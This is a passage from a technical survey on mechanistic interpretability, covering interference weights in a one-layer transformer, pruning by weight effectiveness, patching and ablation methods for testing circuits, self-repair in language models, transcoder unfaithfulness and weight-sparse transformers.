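Turner and colleagues find the result intuitive, because training to lower the loss strongly corrects the weights that most affect the output and barely corrects those that hardly affect it. Part of the pattern also follows from the definitions, at least for weights into logits, where a highly effective weight can be harmful only if the model's probabilities have a large and consistent error. The definitions don't imply that such errors are rare, but in the sample they are rare or absent among the most effective weights.

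Size gives a much less reliable ranking. In a plot of helpfulness against weight size, the most helpful weights were clearly separated from the harmful ones in some families but not in others. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so removing the small weights would discard helpful ones and keep some harmful ones.

The total harm is small. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, the effects of the helpful weights added up to about 13 times those of the harmful ones. These sums come from removing one weight at a time, so they don't measure how much the model would improve if all its harmful weights were removed at once.

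About 315 million of the 331 million weights had some effect on the predictions over 537 million tokens. By contrast, in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, many feature pairs were never active together in 150 million tokens. The difference is partly because a token in the one-layer model's vocabulary appears far more often than a typical feature in a dictionary of 10 million, and because a logit has no threshold to pass, so every contribution changes the probabilities at least slightly. Most interference weights in the one-layer model therefore have a very small effect rather than none, and calling them irrelevant requires deciding how small an effect to ignore.

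### Beyond one small model

The weight from "IN" to "utions" shows that a large virtual weight need not be useful. This one exception doesn't mean that large weights are usually misleading, since those of the Chinese feature are among its most helpful. The logit lens, a common technique that multiplies a vector inside a model by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes, also depends on weights of this kind being informative. To know whether a large weight matters, we also need to know what else reaches its target at the same time.

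Turner and colleagues studied a single training run, so their results don't show how often a weight's size is misleading in other models. Training the same model again from a different random seed would be a useful check. In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, the real weights agreed between runs, but the interference weights didn't. If the large weight from "IN" to "utions" is the same sort of interference, a second run would probably lack it, although it might have others like it.

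The results for features also depend on the transcoder, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of its features have more than one meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can resolve the superposition of neurons within a layer. In the transcoders they examined, the features that matched no neuron didn't help explain the model's local behaviour. They did not test this model, but if the same holds here, some of the scores for the three families that involve features reflect the transcoder more than the MLP. The direct weights from tokens to logits don't depend on the transcoder.

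Small models may also be a poor guide to large ones. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), the blogger thezvi discusses Nick Cammarata's argument that superposition did not cause the polysemantic neurons in early small models. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped propose that explanation originally, but he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1 detects a V shape they share. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. thezvi considers this an important advance but thinks some of the reaction was exaggerated.

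If Cammarata is right, researchers studying large models may be able to use neurons as their units and do without a transcoder, but interference weights would remain. The tokens in Turner and colleagues' model are clear units, yet the weights between them still contain interference because 5,120 inputs share 256 dimensions. Neurons in a large model are also connected through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference when researchers divide a model's parameters into components instead of using features.

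A one-layer model also has no connections between MLP features, since they are all in the same layer. Researchers most want to read these connections in larger models, and they looked confusing in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model. Turner and colleagues' weights from tokens into features are the closest equivalent. Their target features have a threshold, but their sources are tokens, which are either present or absent, whereas a feature can be active to any degree and may itself be polysemantic.

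The two measures would be hard to apply to that case because they require too much computation for most types of connection in frontier models. Researchers at Anthropic still use TWERA in frontier models, and found in May 2026 that using it to rank a feature's downstream connections modestly improved predictions of which features would change a model's answers.

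## How many connections can be removed at once

If we could delete most of the virtual weights without changing the predictions much, the rest might be few enough to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this by ranking all 331 million weights of the one-layer transformer by effectiveness and setting them to zero, starting with the least effective. At each density, Turner and colleagues measure the loss on text they did not use for training or scoring.

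Removing the first 45% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats. With 30% of the weights left, the loss was 0.011 nats above the full model's, and with 15% left it was 0.070 nats above, which lowers the geometric mean of the probability on the right token by about 7%. The full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing, so the pruned model keeps nearly all of that improvement even with 15% of the weights.

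At 1% density, however, the predictions were much worse, even though the 3.3 million remaining weights slightly outnumber the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The original model does better with fewer numbers because each of its parameters contributes to many virtual weights.

Removing the smallest weights first gave a far higher loss at every density than removing the weights with the lowest effectiveness first. Turner and colleagues also pruned each family separately, split by sign, and pruning by effectiveness again worked better than pruning by size, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

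Size can also be a poor guide to how much an ordinary parameter matters. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), removing the largest parameters of several models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it, changed the loss by less than about 0.001 nats. Yet Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* that deleting small parameters remains a competitive way to compress networks. Earlier researchers removed about 90% of the parameters of vision models this way without hurting accuracy, but they retrained the networks afterwards, so the remaining parameters could adjust. Turner and colleagues don't retrain, because they want to describe the model they already have.

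### How many weights help

A ranking by effectiveness keeps harmful weights if their effects are large enough. Turner and colleagues used the helpfulness scores from their random sample of 7,765 to estimate how many weights a perfect filter would have to keep.

In the sample, 47.6% of the weights had a positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Some of the positive values could be noise, but tens of percent of the weights still had a positive mean after the researchers excluded every weight whose confidence interval included zero.

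Most of the benefit comes from a small share of the weights. The most helpful 2.43% of the sample accounts for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% accounts for 99%. The table converts these shares into numbers of weights for the whole model. Its last column assumes that a person spends ten seconds on each weight and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Weights to keep | Density | Number | Years to read |
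|---|---|---|---|
| All with positive mean helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million | 219 |
| Most effective, loss up by 0.011 nats | 30% | 99 million | 138 |
| Most effective, loss up by 0.070 nats | 15% | 50 million | 69 |
| Most helpful, 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 63 |
| Most helpful, 90% of total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 11 |

The top row counts every helpful weight equally, however little it helps. By that standard the model is dense, and no filter could make it sparse without removing some helpful weights. The bottom row suggests that a much smaller model could keep most of the performance. But 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 weights, so this estimate is less certain than the one for the share of helpful weights.

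Keeping 90% of the helpfulness may also be less impressive than it sounds. Scaled up from the sample to the whole model, the positive effects total about 6.1 nats. Losing a tenth of that would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, enough to cut the geometric mean of the probability on the right token almost in half. Losing 1% would raise the loss by about 0.06 nats, which is close to the measured increase from pruning to 15% density. Removing the harmful weights, whose effects total about 0.5 nats, might offset some of this increase. These estimates assume that the effects of single weights are additive.

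Turner and colleagues are unsure which share of the helpfulness is the best guide. They note that keeping 2% of the virtual weights would leave about twice as many numbers as the original model has, which could be worthwhile if all of them were easy to interpret. That would still be a lot to read, since the 8 million weights in the bottom row come to nearly 900 for each of the model's 9,216 tokens, positions and features.

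### Why single effects do not add up

Suppose two weights lead to the same logit and contribute a and b to it on the same token of text. If p is the probability of the target token, the second-order estimate of the effect of removing both is

½p(1 − p)(a + b)² = ½p(1 − p)a² + ½p(1 − p)b² + p(1 − p)ab

The first two terms on the right are the weights' separate scores. The last term appears only when we remove both, and it can be positive or negative. For a target with a probability of 0.3, the results in nats are:

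| Contributions | Sum of separate scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| +1 and +1 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The difference grows with the number of weights. If 100 weights each add 0.01 to this logit, their separate scores add up to about 0.001 nats, but removing them all has an effect of 0.105 nats. If half of them subtract 0.01 instead, removing them all has no effect.

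The pruning results hint at this. At each density, no removed weight has an effectiveness score above the cutoff. From the cutoffs at 55%, 30% and 15%, the scores of all the weights removed by 15% density add up to at most 0.052 nats, but the loss rose by 0.070 nats. Effectiveness and loss are different measures, which may explain some of the gap, but we would also expect a gap like this if many of the removed weights pushed the predictions in the same direction.

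Yu and colleagues suspect that scoring parameters separately has limited pruning methods based on each parameter's effect. Their method includes a term for every pair of removed parameters, then swaps parameters in and out of the removed set to find removals whose effects cancel. It did better than other methods when they removed a large share of a network. Like Optimal Brain Surgeon, though, it needs information about pairs, which is impractical for virtual weights.

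A ranking of connections can be misleading when inputs nearly cancel, as the two inputs from position do in the transformer's newline feature. Removing only one of them would disturb the feature, while removing both would be nearly equivalent to changing its threshold by a constant.

Weights can also be redundant with each other. Suppose two weights each add 5 to the logit of the right token, giving it a probability of 99.9%. Removing one lowers the probability to 88% and raises the loss by 0.13 nats. Removing both lowers it to 4.7% and raises the loss by 3.05 nats, about 12 times the sum of the separate effects. The second-order estimate for removing either one alone is only 0.011 nats, even lower than the actual 0.13, so a ranking by effectiveness could put both among the weights to remove.

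Researchers have measured something similar with whole attention heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing them lowers the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. It also proves that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if we look only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model. The paper therefore removes the main heads first and then measures which other heads become more important. This ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads one at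 a time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that such components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal removes this opposition rather than activating a backup. To test this, they gradually changed the signal in one or two neurons that each of four language models uses to judge whether a statement is true. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, as expected under this explanation, and 52 of those worked against the signal. The strength of a component's response also correlated with how closely its input weights aligned with the main neurons' output weights, so the connections in the weights were informative here. Under either explanation, a component's effect depends on what else we have removed.

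### Learning one order for every density

We can train a mask instead of scoring each weight separately. A mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each component to keep. Olah and colleagues suggested learning a mask over virtual weights in their 2025 note. Most earlier methods penalize keeping components and need a new training run for each density. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns a single ordering of components for all densities. Each smaller set of components fits inside the next larger one, like the Russian nesting dolls the method is named after.

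The method gives every component a score, initially zero. At each training step it picks a random number k of components to keep and calculates the mask

mask = sigmoid(score + c)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant c is chosen so that the mask values add up to k. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask is about (0.71, 0.25, 0.04) for k = 1 and (0.96, 0.75, 0.29) for k = 2. The order is the same in both cases because only c has changed. The method then runs the model with the mask, replacing part of each component with a substitute value. It adjusts the scores to lower the loss while keeping the model fixed.

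Each component's score therefore depends on how useful it is when others are partly missing. If two components back each other up, the method can learn to keep at least one of them. For the final test, Arora and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring components and fully replace the others.

They tried this on their version of the 2025 toy model. The learned order did far better than ranking by size, ERA, TWERA or how often features were active together. Its best subset had a lower loss than the full model, which shows that some of the model's weights are harmful as a group. Adding up their separate effects could not establish this.

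A subset can have a low loss without containing the right circuit, though. Expected Gradients, an older method that averages gradients between two inputs, was better than Matryoshka Attribution at finding the connections built into the task. Matryoshka Attribution can lower the loss by keeping an interference weight that happens to correct another one.

A similar caution applies to its score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced to compare interpretability methods. In one part of the benchmark, each method identifies the components, or the connections between them, that matter most for a task such as addition or the sentence about Mary and John. The test keeps different shares of them, from 0.1% to 100%, replaces the rest with their values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong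 answers remains. Arora and colleagues scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

A method that exactly matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A method can score higher if its subsets leave out components that favour the wrong answer, because the difference is then larger than in the full model. A score of 5.6 is therefore good evidence that the method finds components that support the right answer, but it doesn't show that the subset behaves like the full model. Because the score depends mostly on large subsets, Arora and colleagues added a second measure that gives more weight to small subsets and counts how often the right answer still has the higher logit. On that measure, their standard method was either the best or close behind integrated gradients, a relative of Expected Gradients.

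These benchmark tasks are much narrower than predicting all kinds of text. Turner and colleagues used only hand-designed scores, so we don't yet know how much sparser a learned order could make the one-layer transformer.

### Dense computation or the wrong units

Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring method will do much better than theirs with the current units. Nearly half of the sampled weights help, and pruning by effectiveness already reaches a density of tens of percent before the loss rises. They think the remaining density is due more to the units than to the model. Like some of the transcoder features, the attention heads probably have more than one meaning, and even tokens may be a poor choice of unit.

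Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them. Connecting every word-ending token directly to every word-beginning token takes a million weights. All of them could help a little, so a filter that keeps helpful weights would remove none. With an intermediate unit for "a word has just ended", we would need only 2,000 weights.

The 21 million direct weights from tokens and positions to logits must be partly redundant in this way, because they are computed from two matrices that hold only 2.4 million numbers. A shorter description exists, but it may not be readable. For example, the 256 dimensions of the residual stream provide a shorter description, but each dimension mixes many meanings.

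Some evidence from other models suggests that the choice of units matters. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) looked at how many of a model's hidden units are needed to read out a feature. In every model it tested, the readouts were sparser in the model's own units than after a random rotation, which mixes the units without losing any information. This shows that the same representation can look more or less sparse depending on the units used, although a random mixture is a weak baseline.

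*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that overlap between strongly correlated features can also be useful, so many weights might help even if the underlying computation is simple. A single shared factor, such as the language of the text, could produce small helpful weights between thousands of tokens. These weights would count as real under the loss definition, even though a description with a unit for the language wouldn't need to list them separately.

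The alternative is that the computation is dense. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) estimated how much of a language model's computation is needed for individual predictions and found no evidence that it is generally sparse. This is a problem for circuit analysis, which assumes that a small part of the network can explain a behaviour. But any such estimate depends on how the model is divided into parts, so it can't rule out a sparser description that uses different parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that forcing more weights to zero during training, with the same total number of parameters, made models less capable. That suggests the extra connections are useful, at least when the model has to learn within a fixed architecture.

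A language model also has many small effects to learn, because almost any token slightly changes the probability of many others and training rewards the model for using those differences. Some of them follow general patterns that a better unit could capture. Others are separate facts, such as "San" often coming before "Francisco", and no choice of units would reduce all of these to a few rules.

We can't tell which explanation is right from results on one model with one set of units. Turner and colleagues suggest using their measures to recognise better units, because better units should let us discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful. The parameter components that Goodfire studies are one candidate. A fair comparison would also have to count the effort of understanding each unit, because we could always get fewer connections by making the units more complicated.

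## Checking connections by intervention in larger models

In the one-layer transformer, a formula gives the effect of removing any weight that feeds into a logit. Larger models have no such formula for most connections, because a change in one layer alters what every later layer computes. Researchers instead choose a few connections that seem important, change activations while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as expected.

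### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching uses two prompts. One might be the sentence about Mary and John, which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The other has the same structure but three unrelated names, so it has no right answer. Researchers run the second prompt and save the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the first prompt, replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Mary" falls relative to the logit for "John", the component was carrying information about the names.

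*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the method takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run of the model. The patched output also reaches every later component through the residual stream, so the test can show that a head matters but not which of its connections matter.

Path patching narrows the change to what one later component receives. The recipe in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tests the connection from a sender to a receiver in three steps:

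1. Run both prompts and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the first prompt with the sender's output from the second, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the first prompt again with the receiver set to this value, and let everything after it respond. Compare the logits with the original ones.

The MLPs also respond in step 2, so the result includes any path from the sender through an MLP to the receiver. To test only the direct path that a virtual weight describes, researchers would have to hold the MLPs fixed as well.

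Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, this gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies of the prompt are the same. Replacing only x₃ with a different prompt tests the path that runs through both layers. The number of copies doubles with each layer, so testing every path in a deep model is impractical.

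They used this method to check the standard account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers. They scored the account on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means matching the model's loss on every example. The paths in the standard account scored 28%, and adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 49%. So a circuit can contain only real connections and still leave out much of what the model does.

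*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) counts 32,491 connections between whole heads and MLPs in GPT-2, and roughly a million in larger models. It ablates each connection directly only in GPT-2, because every one needs its own run. There are far more connections between transcoder features.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation. The estimate for each component is

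estimated effect = slope × (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt)

This works if the slope stays about the same between the two activations. Suppose a head gives one position 99.9% of its attention, and the patch lowers that position's score by 10. The slope at the starting point is about 0.001, so the estimate is that the position's share falls by 0.01, to about 99%. The share actually falls by 0.96, to about 4%.

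*AtP* (2024) finds that the method misses important components because of saturated attention of this kind and because large positive and negative effects can cancel in the estimate. The paper corrects for both, and suggests patching random groups of low-scoring components to put a limit on how much the estimates missed. Researchers usually test only the highest-scoring components directly, so they would otherwise never test a component that the estimate wrongly ranked near the bottom.

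*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with direct patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in effects, depending on the model and task. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the patched component. One GPT-2 head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by the estimate.

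Their correction adds a second-order term, as effectiveness does for the output probabilities, and requires one more backward pass. It moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the error on the task with two names from 20% to 8%. In the much smaller Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a quadratic approximation. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

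Another approach averages the slope at several points between the two activations. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 2 to 29 GPU-hours for their single-step correction. A more accurate estimate still only predicts what direct patching would find, so any problems with the patching experiment remain.

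### Zero, mean and resample ablation

One such problem is what to put in place of the original activation. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1 to a target whose other inputs add up to −2. If the target has a threshold of zero, its activation is 2. The result of ablating the source depends on the substitute:

| Substitute | Source's activation | Target's activation |
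|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over similar prompts | 3 | 1 |
| Value from another prompt | 5 | 3 |

Zero ablation removes everything the source contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps the source's average contribution and removes only this prompt's deviation from it. Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, so researchers have to average over many prompts to get a stable estimate. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both measured by setting a connection to zero, so they can be high for a connection that contributes the same amount on every input, even though mean ablation would show no effect.

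Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the type of ablation partly determines the task. In the example with John and Mary, mean ablation over similar sentences tests only how the model chooses between the names, while zero ablation also tests how the model knows that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a small transformer whose correct circuit is known, because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a program. The program calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries the positions of the tokens to an attention head. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every prompt. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic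 search methods based on resample ablation against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the circuit for resample ablation, and searched for connections rather than whole components, all three found it perfectly.

Researchers usually judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. They call this score faithfulness, but a circuit could score well and still reach the answer differently from the model. The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference between the two names in the prompt. Miller and colleagues changed details of the test and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating at every token position lowered it. The original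 hypothesis specified connections at particular token positions, and the version of the test that best matched it gave a median score well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 98%, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

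Work from 2026 has made the choices more explicit without settling on one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) always evaluates a circuit together with a stated patching method, which can include substitute values learned by training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and measures faithfulness from a baseline in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

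It also ablates the circuit itself and checks that performance falls close to the baseline. A circuit that omits backup components could pass the first test but fail the second. Even so, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes circuit faithfulness as "notoriously fragile".

The circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two names scored 0.14 on sequence completion, and a circuit found on sequences scored −0.15 on the name sentences. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.84 on names and 0.46 on sequences. Two gradient-based methods gave the same ordering as direct ablation, so errors in the gradient estimates are unlikely to explain the pattern.

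### When removing a used connection changes little

A model may be using a connection even if ablating it has little effect, because later components can compensate for the ablation. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of this self-repair, which is also called the Hydra effect, after *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023).

One study measured the effect of each attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top token's logit when everything else stays the same. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers. The total effect was smaller in most layers and on most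 prompts.

After the ablation, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token's logit than before, and late MLPs that normally lower this logit did so less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that researchers had suspected was the cause.

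Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit ended up higher than before. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows:

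change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

Here r is the old divisor divided by the new one. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone makes the head's contribution appear more than a third smaller than it is. The one-layer transformer of Turner and colleagues has no normalisation, so this error does not affect their scores.

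The amount of repair also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always reduced the divisor, while resample ablation reduced it on 91% of those tokens.

Some compensation happens without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions is about −0.2, so if both vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show this pattern.

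A feature may have a strong virtual weight to a target several layers later, while a layer in between cancels part of the signal. Measuring only the direct effect would then overstate the source's influence. The total effect alone could understate how much the intact model uses the connection, because other components may compensate when it is ablated. McGrath and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how later components change, and warn that important components may be more likely to withstand ablation.

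### When a connection passes the test by construction

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. They calculated the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held the MLPs in that range at those values, and let the later layers respond. They also kept the attention patterns fixed. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either the Jordan features or the general sport features greatly changed the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group less. This supports the graph's picture of two mostly separate paths, although a positive result can be misleading too.

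But these experiments can hardly fail to confirm a direct connection between two features. Suppose a source has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1 to its target. Researchers often reverse a feature's activation, here from 4 to −4, instead of setting it to zero. To do this, they subtract 8 times the source's decoder vector from the residual stream, which the target's encoder vector reads. The target's input from this connection must therefore fall by 8. Ameisen and colleagues note that this result is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the target reads.

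An interference weight would also pass this test. If two unrelated features have a large virtual weight between them, a big enough change to the source will move the target's input by the predicted amount, even if the two are never active together on real text. The experiment confirms that V was calculated correctly, but not that the model uses the connection.

The useful evidence from an intervention is its effect more than one step downstream. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a token's logit. Changing A will almost automatically change B, even if the graph is wrong about C and the token. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36+59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed its features for a number ending in 6, the later features for sums ending in 5 weakened, the features for the approximate size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the model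 answered 98. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The graph predicted which path would be disrupted, but not which wrong digit would replace the 5.

These case studies are fairly lenient tests, and a graph makes much more detailed predictions than they check. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, checked the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features well below zero to change the model's answer.

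In a broader check on 20 prompts, they also ablated every feature in each graph and compared the graph's predicted influence on later features with the measured change in their activations. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.72. Few pairs with a large predicted influence showed no effect. But the comparison ignores whether each effect was positive or negative. It also includes directly connected pairs, for which agreement is nearly automatic, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict influence through longer chains.

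A harder test is whether the substitute model responds to changes the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, so they pointed in broadly the same direction but were far from identical. The two figures are consistent, since two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

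The errors grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at matching the direction of the response and much worse at matching its size, although they reproduced the MLPs' normal outputs more accurately. So improving a transcoder's reconstruction doesn't necessarily make its connections more like the model's. The researchers suspect the errors in size come from holding normalisation fixed in the substitute.

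### When the transcoder computes the answer differently

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. He presents the work as preliminary, with low confidence in its claims. The layer takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns the same solution. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and produces the whole output for it:

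contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The layer has no such feature. The transcoder learns it because training rewards having few active features, and for p this one feature can replace the three that the layer's own method needs.

The two mechanisms give the same output on p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the extra feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 and gives the correct output of 1 in each of the first three dimensions. If we lower the first input to 0.5, the real layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the extra feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because all three of its outputs depend on all three inputs.

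The virtual weights would show this false dependence. An earlier feature that writes only to the first dimension has a positive virtual weight to the extra feature, which connects to later features that read the second and third dimensions. A circuit diagram would include that path, even though the first input has no effect on the second and third outputs in the real layer. This error is separate from interference, because the connection can be active on real text and help the transcoder predict the right output even though the real layer doesn't compute the output that way.

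As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how each output responds to each input. At p, the real layer's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere for the first three dimensions, while the extra feature's table has ones everywhere. Penalising the difference removed the extra feature in the toy model. In a real model, a perfect match may be undesirable. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would reproduce the small components too.

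Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to depart from the model, because an early feature can write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that computes a logical function to show that these transcoders can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same answer. For example, if A activates B and B activates C in the model, the transcoder can have A produce C's output directly.

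Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show these interactions. If the original model works this way, it uses the missing connections, and no filter on the cross-layer transcoder's virtual weights could recover them.

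## Models and components designed to have fewer connections

The methods described above try to separate a trained model's useful connections from the rest. Researchers have also tried to make connections readable by training a model with very few weights or by dividing an existing model into different units. These changes can remove interference, but they may only move it elsewhere, for example into the errors of an approximate copy of the model.

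### Training with most weights at zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

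Having fewer connections reduces the overlap that causes interference. Most of the models had 2,048 residual dimensions. Suppose one neuron writes to four of them and another reads from four, with both sets chosen at random. The chance that they share any dimension is about 0.8%, so the virtual weight between the two neurons is usually exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, both neurons would use every dimension, and the virtual weight between them would almost never be zero.

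The researchers also gave the model a dense table with one weight for every pair of tokens. The model adds the current token's row directly to the logits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Training can adjust each entry separately because the entries don't share an embedding, so the table doesn't have to contain useless connections like the one from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer transformer. This path has no interference because it has no compression, but the table grows with the square of the vocabulary.

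To measure how readable the rest of the model was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible and froze the others at their average activation over the training data. A node is a neuron, one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual dimension. The remaining circuit usually had to reach a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

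The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening quote. One is positive for both types of quote, while the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which type of quote closes it. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task.

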